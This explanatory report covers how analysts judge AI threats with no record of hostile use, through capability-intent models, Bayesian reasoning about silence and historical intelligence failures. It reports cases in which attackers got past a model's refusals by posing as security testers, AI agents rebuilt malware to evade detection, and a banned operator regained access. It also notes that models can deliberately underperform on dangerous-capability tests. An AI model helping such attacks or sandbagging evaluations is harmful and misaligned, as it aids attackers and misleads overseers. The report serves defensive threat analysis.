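# Assessing AI threats that have no record of hostile use

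## What a threat assessment is, and which AI threats have a record

A threat assessment is a reasoned judgement about who might do deliberate harm, by what means, to whom and how soon. Intelligence services, police forces, armies and corporate security teams write them for others to act on, such as a minister deciding whether to ban a supplier or a hospital deciding what to spend on its network. Most assessments rely on history. An analyst judging the danger of car bombs can study earlier car bombs, the people who built them and the plots police broke up.

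Some of the most discussed dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have little or no such history. Governments worry about an epidemic designed with a model's help, about foreign-made models that fail on command, and about a state so far ahead in AI that it can dictate terms to the rest. All of these would be hostile use, meaning that a state or group deliberately uses an AI system to harm, coerce or spy on another. The record of a given hostile use consists of its publicly documented cases, including attempts that failed or were stopped. Where the record is empty, an analyst can err by raising an alarm over a danger that does not exist or by waiting for proof of one that does.

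### The terms

People use the word *threat* both for a party that might attack and for a weakness that the attacker could exploit. TaoSecurity's *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), a blog post on computer security, uses *threat* only for a party with the capability and intention to attack, and calls the weakness a *vulnerability*. An intruder who breaks into a web server through a software flaw is a threat, and the flaw is a vulnerability even if no intruder ever exploits it.

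Official definitions of a threat differ. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, DHS (2010), distinguishes an adversary, who may intend harm but lack the capability, from a threat, which has both intent and capability. Yet *Definitions*, a page from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, takes a wider definition from the same lexicon, covering any natural or man-made occurrence, person, entity or action that "has or indicates the potential to harm". A powerful model in a rival's hands is a threat under the wide definition, but under the narrow one it is a threat only if the rival also intends to use it. Analysts who agree on every fact about the model can still disagree about whether it is a threat, so an assessment should state which definition it uses. The narrow definition fits hostile use better because hostile use is always deliberate.

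*Capability* is what an actor could do with the AI, people, materials and access it has. DHS ties an adversary's capability to a particular method of attack, such as a truck bomb or malware.

*Intent* is what an actor plans to do, or would do in a given situation. The second part matters for states because a government may have no plan to sabotage anyone this year and still be ready to do it in a war.

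*Opportunity* is the chance to use a capability against a target. A writer for SecurityWeek recalls rules of engagement that allowed action only against someone who had displayed capability, opportunity and intent together, and adds that a business on the internet has no safe zone to withdraw to. Online attackers therefore seldom lack opportunity, though attackers who need a laboratory or a launch site often do.

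*Vulnerability* is commonly measured as the likelihood that an attack succeeds if someone attempts it, according to the DHS usage that IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces. If the chance of an attempt is 10 per cent and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 30 per cent, the chance of a successful attack is 3 per cent. Better defences lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, even when the attacker's plans stay the same.

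### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer set down the relation between two of these terms in an article on the arms race:

*Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent*

Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces a common adage of defence analysts to this line. Singer was writing about disarmament. Because he multiplied capability by intent, the perceived threat falls to zero if either does, and he proposed reducing capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. The Cold War instead ended when the intent disappeared, which Greenhough attributes to the fall of the Soviet Union.

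Analysts were already pairing capability with intent before Singer gave the model a memorable form. Vandepeer (2011), in *Rethinking threat*, finds the same pairing in an American combat intelligence manual from 1936 and in British and American assessments of the Soviet Union from the late 1940s onwards. In that period the British and Americans largely agreed about what the Soviet Union could do but differed about what it intended to do. Vandepeer objects that British, American and Australian agencies went on using the model for decades with very little criticism of it.

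To assess capability, the first term, an analyst lists which models the actor can use, who operates them, and what materials and money it has, then checks whether the parts work together. Much of this leaves traces in purchases, publications and tests. To assess intent, the second term, the analyst considers the actor's aims, past conduct and likely gains. Intent can change quickly, for example under a new leader. UK government guidance on terrorism threat levels makes the same division. Analysts judge capability, including the possible scale of an attack, from previous attacks or from intelligence, and they judge intentions from the group's overall aims and the targets it would consider. MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* describes the information behind these judgements as often fragmentary. Analysts have even less information about a threat with no record, because there are no previous attacks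 to study.

Both terms are labeled "estimated" because Singer's product measures perceived threat, and the product has no natural unit. Suppose an analyst scores both terms from 0 to 1. A state with a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.1 scores 0.09, and so does a group with 0.3 for each. The two cases call for different responses, because the state could become dangerous quickly if its leaders changed their minds, while the group would still have to develop the capability. The two estimates should therefore stay visible beside the product. Multiplying the terms also means that if an analyst enters zero for intent because nobody has yet committed the act, the threat score is zero no matter what the actor is able to do.

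### Turning a worry into a question

Neither term means much until the analyst knows which act is in question. Compare two versions of one worry.

Bad: *Is Chinese AI a danger to Taiwan's power supply?*

Good: *Will an organisation under the direction of the Chinese government use an AI system to cut electricity to at least 100,000 customers in Taiwan between 1 January and 31 December 2027?*

A good threat assessment names an actor, an act, a target and a period. Without these details, almost anything seems relevant, from a test score for a new Chinese model to a speech in Beijing, and no event could prove the analyst wrong.

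Naming the actor establishes whose staff, budgets and orders the analyst should study, and excludes criminals who merely work from Chinese territory. Distinguishing the actor from those criminals has become harder. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team.

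The act is cutting the supply, so spying on the grid operator does not count, and the same organisation might spy for years without cutting any power. The 100,000-customer threshold excludes trivial faults. The phrase "use an AI system" is still the loosest part of the question, because it covers a hacker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a script. An analyst who cares about uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the other tools it already has, should specify in the question how large the AI's part must be.

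The period an assessment covers also affects how useful current evidence is. The British guidance points out that some attacks take years to plan and others come together quickly, so evidence that nothing is under way today is a good guide to next month but a weaker one to the year after next.

Exact wording matters just as much when reading other people's findings. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Ten weeks later the same group announced that it had, for the first time, seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws with no human in the loop. Anyone who had summarized the September finding as "autonomous attacks do not happen" was out of date by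 the middle of November. The November finding concerns particular stages of an attack, so it does not support the claim that AI runs whole attacks by itself.

### A scale for the record

With the question fixed, the analyst can look up how far anybody has got. OECD's *Name it to tame it* draws the basic line, between an AI hazard, where the development or use of a system could lead to harm, and an AI incident, where it has done so. The OECD counts malfunctions too, which a record of hostile use leaves out. It also counts breaches of rights and harm to property, so that a theft of personal data qualifies as an incident though nobody is hurt. A finer scale splits each side of the line:

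- *Expressed interest:* an actor has asked, planned or researched, and has built nothing that works.
- *Attempt:* an actor has started to build the means or carry out the act, and has failed, been stopped or not finished.
- *Incident:* the act has taken place and done some harm.
- *Serious harm:* people have died, or an essential service has failed for many people.

The steps describe what the public knows. An actor may have gone further in secret.

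### Cyber operations

Hacking has the fullest record of hostile AI use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave their approval at a few points, such as the move from scouting a network to breaking into it and the final choice of data to take. They got the model to cooperate by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences.

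The same investigation showed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

By September 2026 the company was finding that state services, criminals and lone individuals worked in the same way. Its most detailed espionage case concerns operators whose activity it considers consistent with Russian state espionage, and whom public reporting links to the hacking group Midnight Blizzard. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from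 a government technology authority in North Africa. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. On the scale above this is an incident, and a large one for the victims, though Anthropic reports no deaths or service failures.

Google's November 2026 findings show further automation. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server on which a group of AI agents turned newly announced software patches into attacks and launched them. A note in the configuration described the system as a pilot. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in Russian are weak evidence of the operator's identity, and nothing in the account ties the operator to a state. Google's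 analysts stress that attackers still break in the same ways, mainly through stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but now do so faster and at greater scale. For now, the attackers' tools are faster at the expense of stealth, which makes them easier to catch.

The cyber record also includes stopped attempts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) covers attackers' use of AI to exploit software flaws. In its announcement, Google described an actor who had planned a wide-scale attack with one exploit, and judged that its early discovery "may have prevented" the attack. Google was right to hedge, because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. An analyst should therefore record such a case as an attempt, not as a disaster averted.

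### Weapons

The record for conventional weapons is more recent and does not reach as high on the scale. Anthropic's September report contains six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to produce software or specifications for weapons. The other two concern buying goods with both civilian and military uses, and collecting published information about a foreign weapon.

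The Yemen case came closest to hostile use. A cell in the north of the country used Claude in place of human software engineers to work on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal above 2,000 kilometres, and a third missile programme. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests and missed others. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, since its members returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but it has evidence that the cell had already built simulation tools that do not depend on Claude, so closing the accounts did not undo all of its progress.

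A Russia-based team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose human targets without a person's approval. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic judges that the team members were freelancers, not a state body, and could not verify their claims of state funding. In one of the Chinese cases, a researcher with links to military institutes built software for planning how to suppress air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. All of these cases count as attempts at most.

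The use of AI in war belongs in a separate category. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the US intelligence community's annual assessment of March 2026 states that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts. That is very probably a record of serious harm, since targeting directs weapons. But the statement names no specific strikes, and it doesn't show how many people would have lived if planners had not used AI.

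### How good the sources are

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own products. Anthropic decides which cases to publish and sees only how people use Claude. It describes the September 2026 cases as its most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so nobody can calculate from them how common misuse is or whether it is growing. Companies also have reasons both to publicize dramatic cases and to withhold them, because such cases make a model look powerful and its maker look vigilant but also invite regulation.

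Outside sources confirm parts of the record. Microsoft published its own account of one of the Russia-linked group's methods in July 2026. On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for testing network defences. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the bureau's statement that a variety of malicious actors have used the tool against organisations around the world since at least August. This supports the general finding that attackers now let AI agents do much of the work, but it does not confirm any single attribution by Anthropic or Google.

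Press summaries can also place a case higher on the scale than its source does. The Reuters story *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) opens with attempts to use Claude "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic itself described five research projects that could support such weapons, and said explicitly that it was not asserting the scientists intended harm.

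### The record in December 2026

| Threat | Furthest documented step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with AI doing most of the hacking | Incident | Confirmed intrusions in 2025, large thefts of data in 2026 (Anthropic, Anthropic) |
| Theft and extortion by criminals using AI agents | Incident | Breaches of companies and their customers (Anthropic) |
| Attacks on software flaws with no human in the loop | Incident, at pilot scale | One exposed server holding stolen data (Help Net Security) |
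| Covert influence campaigns | Routine use, effect on opinion unknown | Google's analysts, with high confidence (Help Net Security) |
| AI-assisted targeting in war | Use in recent conflicts, AI's share of the harm unknown | US intelligence assessment (Defense One) |
| Missiles and drones developed with a commercial model | Attempt | A rocket test that appears to have failed, a drone swarm in simulation (Anthropic) |
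| Mass-casualty biological attack aided by AI | No attack documented | Dual-use research with no asserted intent to harm (Anthropic) |
| Sabotage through a state-controlled model | No case in Anthropic's report, which does not cover it | Outside its seven areas of harm (Anthropic) |
| Coercion by a state with far superior AI | No case in Anthropic's report, which does not cover it | Outside its seven areas of harm (Anthropic) |

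The last three rows all show no record of hostile use, but this is much weaker evidence of safety for sabotage and coercion than for biology. For biology, Anthropic searched its own platform, found research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and did not take it as a sign that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. A company that watches for misuse of its own model is unlikely to notice a hidden fault in someone else's, and a threat that one government makes to another in private would never pass through its systems. How much a missing record should count depends on how likely it is that someone would have seen the act and made it known.

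### Why one record cannot stand in for another

Under the DHS definition, capability is specific to a method of attack, so the fact that states already use AI to hack does not show that they will use it for worse threats that have no record. Each method needs different people, materials and access. A hacking campaign needs a model, a network connection and targets that are online all day. A biological attack also needs living material and laboratory skill. Sabotage through a model requires that the victim has installed the saboteur's product, and coercion requires a lead over rivals that the victim believes is real.

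Intent does not transfer either. The Russia-linked operators took over the North African authority's central account server, and Anthropic reports that they copied the records. Access of that depth would often let an intruder delete records too, so they may have largely had the capability to destroy government data, and the open question is whether anyone would order it. The Yemen cell's purpose, by contrast, was plain from the missiles it was designing, but it lacked a working rocket, at least on the day of the test. An analyst who pooled the two cases as evidence of "AI-enabled attack" would lose Singer's distinction between capability and intent.

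Some evidence from past hostile use also applies to threats that have no record, and it helps to consider each piece separately. On the question about Taiwan's electricity, the 2025 campaign is good evidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group can get a commercial model to break into well-defended networks abroad, which is one step towards causing a power cut. The air-defence software shows that a researcher close to the Chinese military has used AI to plan against Taiwan, but the targets that Anthropic names are military. In a third case, criminals who had broken into an energy company claimed that they could control the current of car chargers in customers' homes. This case involves the relevant industry, but the actors were criminals rather than the Chinese state, and their control of the chargers is only a claim. The analyst still has to find out whether an AI agent could operate the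 equipment that runs a grid, and in what circumstances Beijing would order a power cut.

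## What the absence of hostile incidents shows

The *detection probability* is the chance that, if a hostile programme or act exists, somebody would have seen it and made it known by now. A lack of reports is good evidence of safety when this chance is high. If it is close to zero, the analyst would have heard nothing either way, so the lack of reports should hardly change the estimate.

### The rule for learning from silence

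The *prior* is the probability that an analyst gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards. Suppose the claim is that a particular state runs a secret programme to develop biological weapons with AI, and the prior is 10 per cent. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would have a programme. If the detection probability is 30 per cent, somebody exposes 30 of those programmes and 70 stay hidden. Of the 970 cases in which nobody exposes a programme, 70 have one, so the posterior is 70/970, or 7.2 per cent. If the detection probability is 90 per cent, only 10 programmes stay hidden among 910 such cases, and the posterior is 1.1 per cent.

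Writing *p* for the prior and *d* for the detection probability, the general rule is:

*posterior = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability, applied to something that did not happen. In this form it assumes that nobody reports a programme that does not exist. That assumption fails for dual-use research, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. Suppose suspicious-looking research would come to light in 60 per cent of cases with a weapons programme and 40 per cent of cases without one. Seeing such research would raise a prior probability of 10 per cent to only 14 per cent, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 7 per cent.

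Anthropic could not determine whether the research in its biological cases was legitimate and erred on the side of caution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

The rule also implies that the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability, always equals the prior. With a prior of 10 per cent and a detection probability of 30 per cent, there is a 3 per cent chance of an exposure, which raises the estimate to 100 per cent, and a 97 per cent chance of silence, which lowers it to 7.2 per cent. The weighted average is 10 per cent. So if a discovery would raise the estimate, silence has to lower it, even if only slightly. An analyst whose estimate would rise in both cases has made a reasoning error, regardless of whether the programme exists.

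### Estimating the detection probability

Nobody publishes tables of detection probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate the probability in stages. A secret programme becomes public only if it leaves a trace, somebody is in a position to see the trace, that person recognizes it, and somebody then publishes the finding. If the chances of these stages are 80, 50, 50 and 50 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the detection probability is 10 per cent. The absence of public reports then lowers a 10 per cent prior probability that the programme exists to only 9.1 per cent.

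Anthropic notes that in the past, governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators uncovered secret weapons work by piecing together recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can now see some of this work directly if the engineers doing it use its model. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

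Anthropic's view has large gaps, though. One platform reached Claude through a service that retains no data. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. In another case, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, where Anthropic can't observe its use. Any single provider is unlikely to notice an actor who is willing to switch models.

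Detection also depends on the actor's skill. Anthropic considers openly stated malice to be often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because a more capable one can make each request look like normal science. A record built from detections of open malice will therefore overrepresent careless actors. An analyst worried about a competent state service should assume a lower probability of detection than for misuse in general.

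For biological weapons, the weakest stage until recently was publication. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that, to its knowledge, no private company in AI or any other field had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for developing such weapons. The public could not tell whether a company had seen nothing or had seen something and told only the authorities. An analyst's argument in 2025, that AI companies watch their users and none had reported a biological case, was therefore very weak.

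Now that one company has published, its future silence will be stronger evidence than its past silence. The disclosure also makes trends harder to read. The number of published company cases rose from none to five in one month because reporting changed, and the research may have been going on at the same rate for years. American analysts misread a similar change in Iraq. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of an official US inquiry, found that satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites more than doubled from 2001 through 2002. The analysts did not know how much coverage had grown, and they took the additional pictures as signs of additional activity.

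A capability is hardest to detect when its owner is saving it for a war. A hidden fault in a widely used AI model is most valuable to a saboteur on the day a conflict starts, and triggering it earlier would reveal it. An analyst should therefore expect years without sabotage whether or not the fault exists. Similarly, peacetime years without an AI-caused power cut in Taiwan are weak evidence about what Beijing would order during a blockade. Preparations may still leave traces before the fault is used. Somebody has to build the fault, test it and keep it working through updates, and an inspector with access to the model can search for it. The analyst should estimate the chance of finding these traces separately, because a lack of sabotage is no substitute for a clean inspection.

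The detection probabilities in the table are illustrative, not measured. Every row starts from the same 10 per cent prior, so the rows differ only in the effect of seeing no incidents.

| Claim | What would expose it | Detection probability | Posterior after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mass-casualty biological attack aided by AI has already taken place | Deaths and hospital reports, though doctors might take it for a natural outbreak | 90% | 1.1% |
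| A state runs a secret biological weapons programme aided by AI | Defectors, purchases, model providers' logs | 30% | 7.2% |
| A state has privately used a lead in AI to coerce another | The victim's decision to speak out | 20% | 8.2% |
| A state has hidden a fault in an AI model for use in war | Inspection of the model, or a leak | 5% | 9.5% |

Analysts should also be careful not to treat every year without exposure as independent evidence. If a programme had an independent 30 per cent chance of being exposed each year, three years without exposure would lower a 10 per cent prior to 3.7 per cent. But if nothing was exposed in any of those years because no outsider had a source inside the programme, the second and third years add almost nothing, and the estimate should stay near the 7 per cent reached after the first year.

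### What a few clean years exclude

How often an act will occur is a separate question from whether a programme exists. Medicine has a standard way to approach this question for events that have never occurred, because surgeons must often quote a risk for a complication they have never seen. Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularized the method in a 1983 article for American doctors, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If each operation carries a risk *q* of the complication, the chance of *n* operations in a row without it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For more than 30 operations, the limit is close to 3/*n*, a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember. After 100 operations without the complication, the upper limit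 is therefore about 3 per cent.

Analysts of AI threats have only a few years to count. For three years, the shortcut 3/*n* gives a useless 100 per cent, so they need to solve (1 − *q*)³ = 0.05 for the annual chance *q*. Three years without an attack rule out, at the 95 per cent level, only an annual chance above 63 per cent. If an attack had a 50 per cent chance of happening each year, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing none in three years. For small samples Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is easy to remember and gives 64 per cent here.

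An upper limit is a poor best estimate. After *n* years without an event, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event in the next year as 1/(*n* + 2), which is 20 per cent after three years. The rule assumes that every annual chance from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible before any data came in. That implies a 50 per cent chance of an attack in the first year, which few people would accept for a catastrophe. Another common starting point, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on chances near 0 and 100 per cent and gives 12.5 per cent after the same three years.

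*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using a prior that contains what the analyst knows, partly because of these conflicts between supposedly neutral priors. Suppose an analyst has grounds to expect a certain attack about once in 20 years, and gives them as much weight as 20 years of observation. Three years without an attack then lower the estimated annual chance from 5 per cent to 4.3 per cent.

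The same article warns against using the 95 per cent limit as a cautious estimate, since it can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. Suppose an attack needs two independent steps, neither of which anyone has seen in three years. Using the 95 per cent limit of 63 per cent for each step gives 40 per cent for the attack, while using Laplace's 20 per cent gives 4 per cent. The analyst's choice of the cautious figure would make the attack look ten times as likely to a minister comparing it with another threat.

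All these figures assume that the danger is the same every year, which is an unsafe assumption while AI capability is growing quickly. If the expected number of attacks over a period is *x*, the chance of seeing none is e⁻ˣ, which falls to 5 per cent when *x* is 3.0. At a constant rate over three years, the upper limit is therefore 1 attack a year. If the rate doubles every year, the 3.0 expected attacks are split across the three years in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so the limit is 1.7 attacks for the latest year and 3.4 for next year. With yearly doubling, even an endless run of earlier clean years would lower next year's limit only to 3.0, because the early years carried so little danger. The analyst cannot tell from the clean record which assumption is right, and so needs separate evidence about how fast capability is growing.

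The possibility of missed attacks raises the upper limit on the attack rate further. If outsiders would learn of only 30 per cent of attacks, three years without a known attack provide as much evidence as 0.9 years of full observation. Assuming a constant attack rate, the limit then rises from 1 attack a year to 3.3.

### Iraq before 2003

American intelligence underestimated and then overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes within 12 years. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq would probably have no nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that the programme was far more advanced than any intelligence service had assessed. They had greatly overestimated their chance of detecting such a programme, and the discovery influenced their work for the next decade.

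In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, which sums up the views of US intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles, no substantial chemical ones and no attempt to restore a nuclear weapons capability after 1991. The failure led to official investigations in three countries. Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) reviews the main American and British reports.

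The WMD Commission criticises analysts because they came to treat missing evidence of weapons as evidence of Iraq's skill at deception, which left them with "a theory that almost could not be disproved". It does not blame them for their high prior, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and could not account for stocks it had declared. But when satellite images from 2001 contradicted an informant who had described mobile biological laboratories, analysts put the discrepancy down to concealment. Iraq said that some aluminium tubes it was buying were for rockets. The CIA called this a probable cover story, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

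The CIA's nuclear analysts told the Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. This implies that every other method had almost no chance of detecting a programme, so finding nothing would barely lower their estimate. Even a high prior should fall faster than that. Suppose it was 80 per cent, and each round of inspections had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding weapons if there were any. The estimate would fall to 67 per cent after one clean round, 50 per cent after two and 33 per cent after three.

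United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and were still reporting largely negative results in early 2003. Britain's Committee of Privy Counsellors, chaired by Lord Butler, was surprised that neither policy-makers nor the agencies re-evaluated the quality of the intelligence at that point (*Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2004, as quoted by Global Policy Forum).

According to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, analysts also failed to ask what Iraq would look like if it had no weapons of mass destruction. That question matters because an observation is evidence of such weapons only if it is more likely with them than without them, and Iraq would have bought tubes for its rockets even if it had none.

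In the analysts' defence, obstruction is different from silence. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that they could see Saddam Hussein suffering real political damage for impeding inspectors, which seemed irrational for a ruler with nothing to hide. If a guilty government is more likely to obstruct than an innocent one, obstruction raises the estimated probability of hidden weapons, and cooperation must lower it. The truth was also hard to discover, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy stocks. A careful analyst in March 2003 could still reasonably have suspected hidden weapons, but should have been less sure of them than in October 2002.

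### Team B and the missing submarine detector

The same error occurred on a smaller scale in a Cold War dispute. In 1976 the head of the CIA had a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge the official estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The organizers deliberately chose people who saw the Soviet threat as more serious than the intelligence agencies did. One of the team's subjects was anti-submarine warfare. The official estimate was that the Soviets had little potential to detect and track American missile submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years.

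Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) pointed to heavy Soviet research since the mid-1960s on non-acoustic detection, which looks for a submarine's magnetic field or wake instead of its sound. After so much spending, the team found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed such systems.

Team B had good reason to think the US was unlikely to detect a deployed Soviet system. US agencies understood little of the technology, and a new source had recently shown that the Soviet military budget for 1970 was twice the American estimate. But a low chance of detection can at most leave the estimated probability of a deployed system unchanged. Finding no system could raise that estimate only if finding nothing were more likely when the Soviets had deployed one than when they had not. The simpler explanation was that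 the research had not yet produced a system worth deploying. Team B had a stronger case when it insisted that the probability of Soviet success was not zero, though the official wording, "little potential", did not quite mean zero.

The Soviet Union did research ways to detect submarines. GeoGarage (2017) describes SOKS, a Soviet device that Russian attack submarines carried to detect another submarine's wake. It can help one submarine follow another, but finding a whole missile fleet across an ocean is much harder.

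Opinion about the exercise remains divided. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) credits the team with exposing several bad habits, above all the assumption that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. The WMD Commission wants agencies to set up their own contrarian teams, but criticizes Team B for arguing only for a harder line. A team free to also argue the other side might have asked what the Soviet navy would look like if its research had failed.

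### Biopreparat, a programme that stayed hidden

Sometimes a secret weapons programme exists even though no attacks have been recorded. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then developed them from the 1970s through Biopreparat, an organization with a civilian front. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's extent only after senior scientists defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

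An analyst in 1978 who started with a prior of 10 per cent and assumed a detection probability of 20 per cent would have lowered the estimate to 8.2 per cent. That is a small step away from the truth, and it leaves good reason to keep looking. With a detection probability of 90 per cent, the estimate would have dropped to 1.1 per cent, and the government might well have moved its spies elsewhere. The rule does not guarantee that every revision goes the right way, and an analyst who overestimates the watchers' ability to detect a threat will be confidently wrong.

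People often overrate the absence of leaks as evidence against a secret programme by counting all its staff instead of only those who know its purpose. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, but Anthropic recalls that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the offensive purpose only when they were promoted to an inner circle. Suppose each person who knows the purpose has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of defecting and revealing it. Exposure within a year is almost certain if 1,000 people know, but the chance is about 10 per cent if only 20 do.

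AI could change this calculation in either direction. The missile cell in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers who might have talked, so it needed to trust fewer people. But the cell also did much of its work where Anthropic, Claude's maker, could find it.

### Testing the slogan

An empty record is evidence against hostile use unless the detection probability is zero or false reports are as likely as true ones. It is not proof, since even with a 90 per cent detection probability, an initial 10 per cent probability of hostile use falls only to 1.1 per cent. People who say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence are right if they mean that an empty record proves nothing for certain. Taken literally, the saying is nearly true of a fault that a saboteur is saving for war, but badly wrong about a mass-casualty attack that hospitals could hardly miss.

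The slogan does most harm when people use it to justify raising an estimate after each suspicious find but never lowering it after a failed search. One safeguard is to decide before a search how much a clean result would lower the estimate. Suppose a government plans to pay for an inspection of a foreign AI model, and its adviser says that finding no hidden fault would not be reassuring at all. The adviser must then believe that the inspection has no chance of finding a fault that is there, and the government should pay for a better inspection. If the adviser thinks the inspection has a 40 per cent chance of finding such a fault, a clean result should lower an estimated 10 per cent chance of a fault to about 6 per cent.

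## Measuring AI capability and projecting its trend

When there is no record of hostile use, an analyst can still test what the AI does. The usual starting point is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. However, a benchmark score describes a model, while a threat assessment concerns the capability of an actor who might use it.

### From a test score to an operation

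The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent. Novices with a model's help scored 28 per cent. The novices may have had older models, but they probably also discarded correct answers because they could not tell which answers were right.

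An exam question also makes clear what is required, which real work seldom does. RAND, an American think tank, asked seven AI agents to name the right biological software for a stated purpose, and many were right about 80 per cent of the time. When RAND put the same question inside a realistic task, accuracy fell for all seven, as the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) reports.

Benchmarks were more useful for ruling out a danger when models did worse than experts, because a company could point to the gap as a sign of safety. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the scores no longer offer that reassurance. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it does mean the analyst needs harder tests.

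Testers then try to find out what a model can do when skilled people push it, a process called *elicitation*. They remove its safeguards, connect it to tools, rewrite the instructions and allow several attempts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five agents real laboratory records up to the point where scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which the testers based on what the laboratory had decided. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use. An attacker expert enough to give such hints would get more out of the same model than a beginner.

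Testers will underestimate a model if they make little effort to elicit its abilities, and overestimate it if they give it hints that the actor could not. Researchers have also shown that a model can deliberately score low on tests for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that testing a model and specialist biological software separately can miss what they do together.

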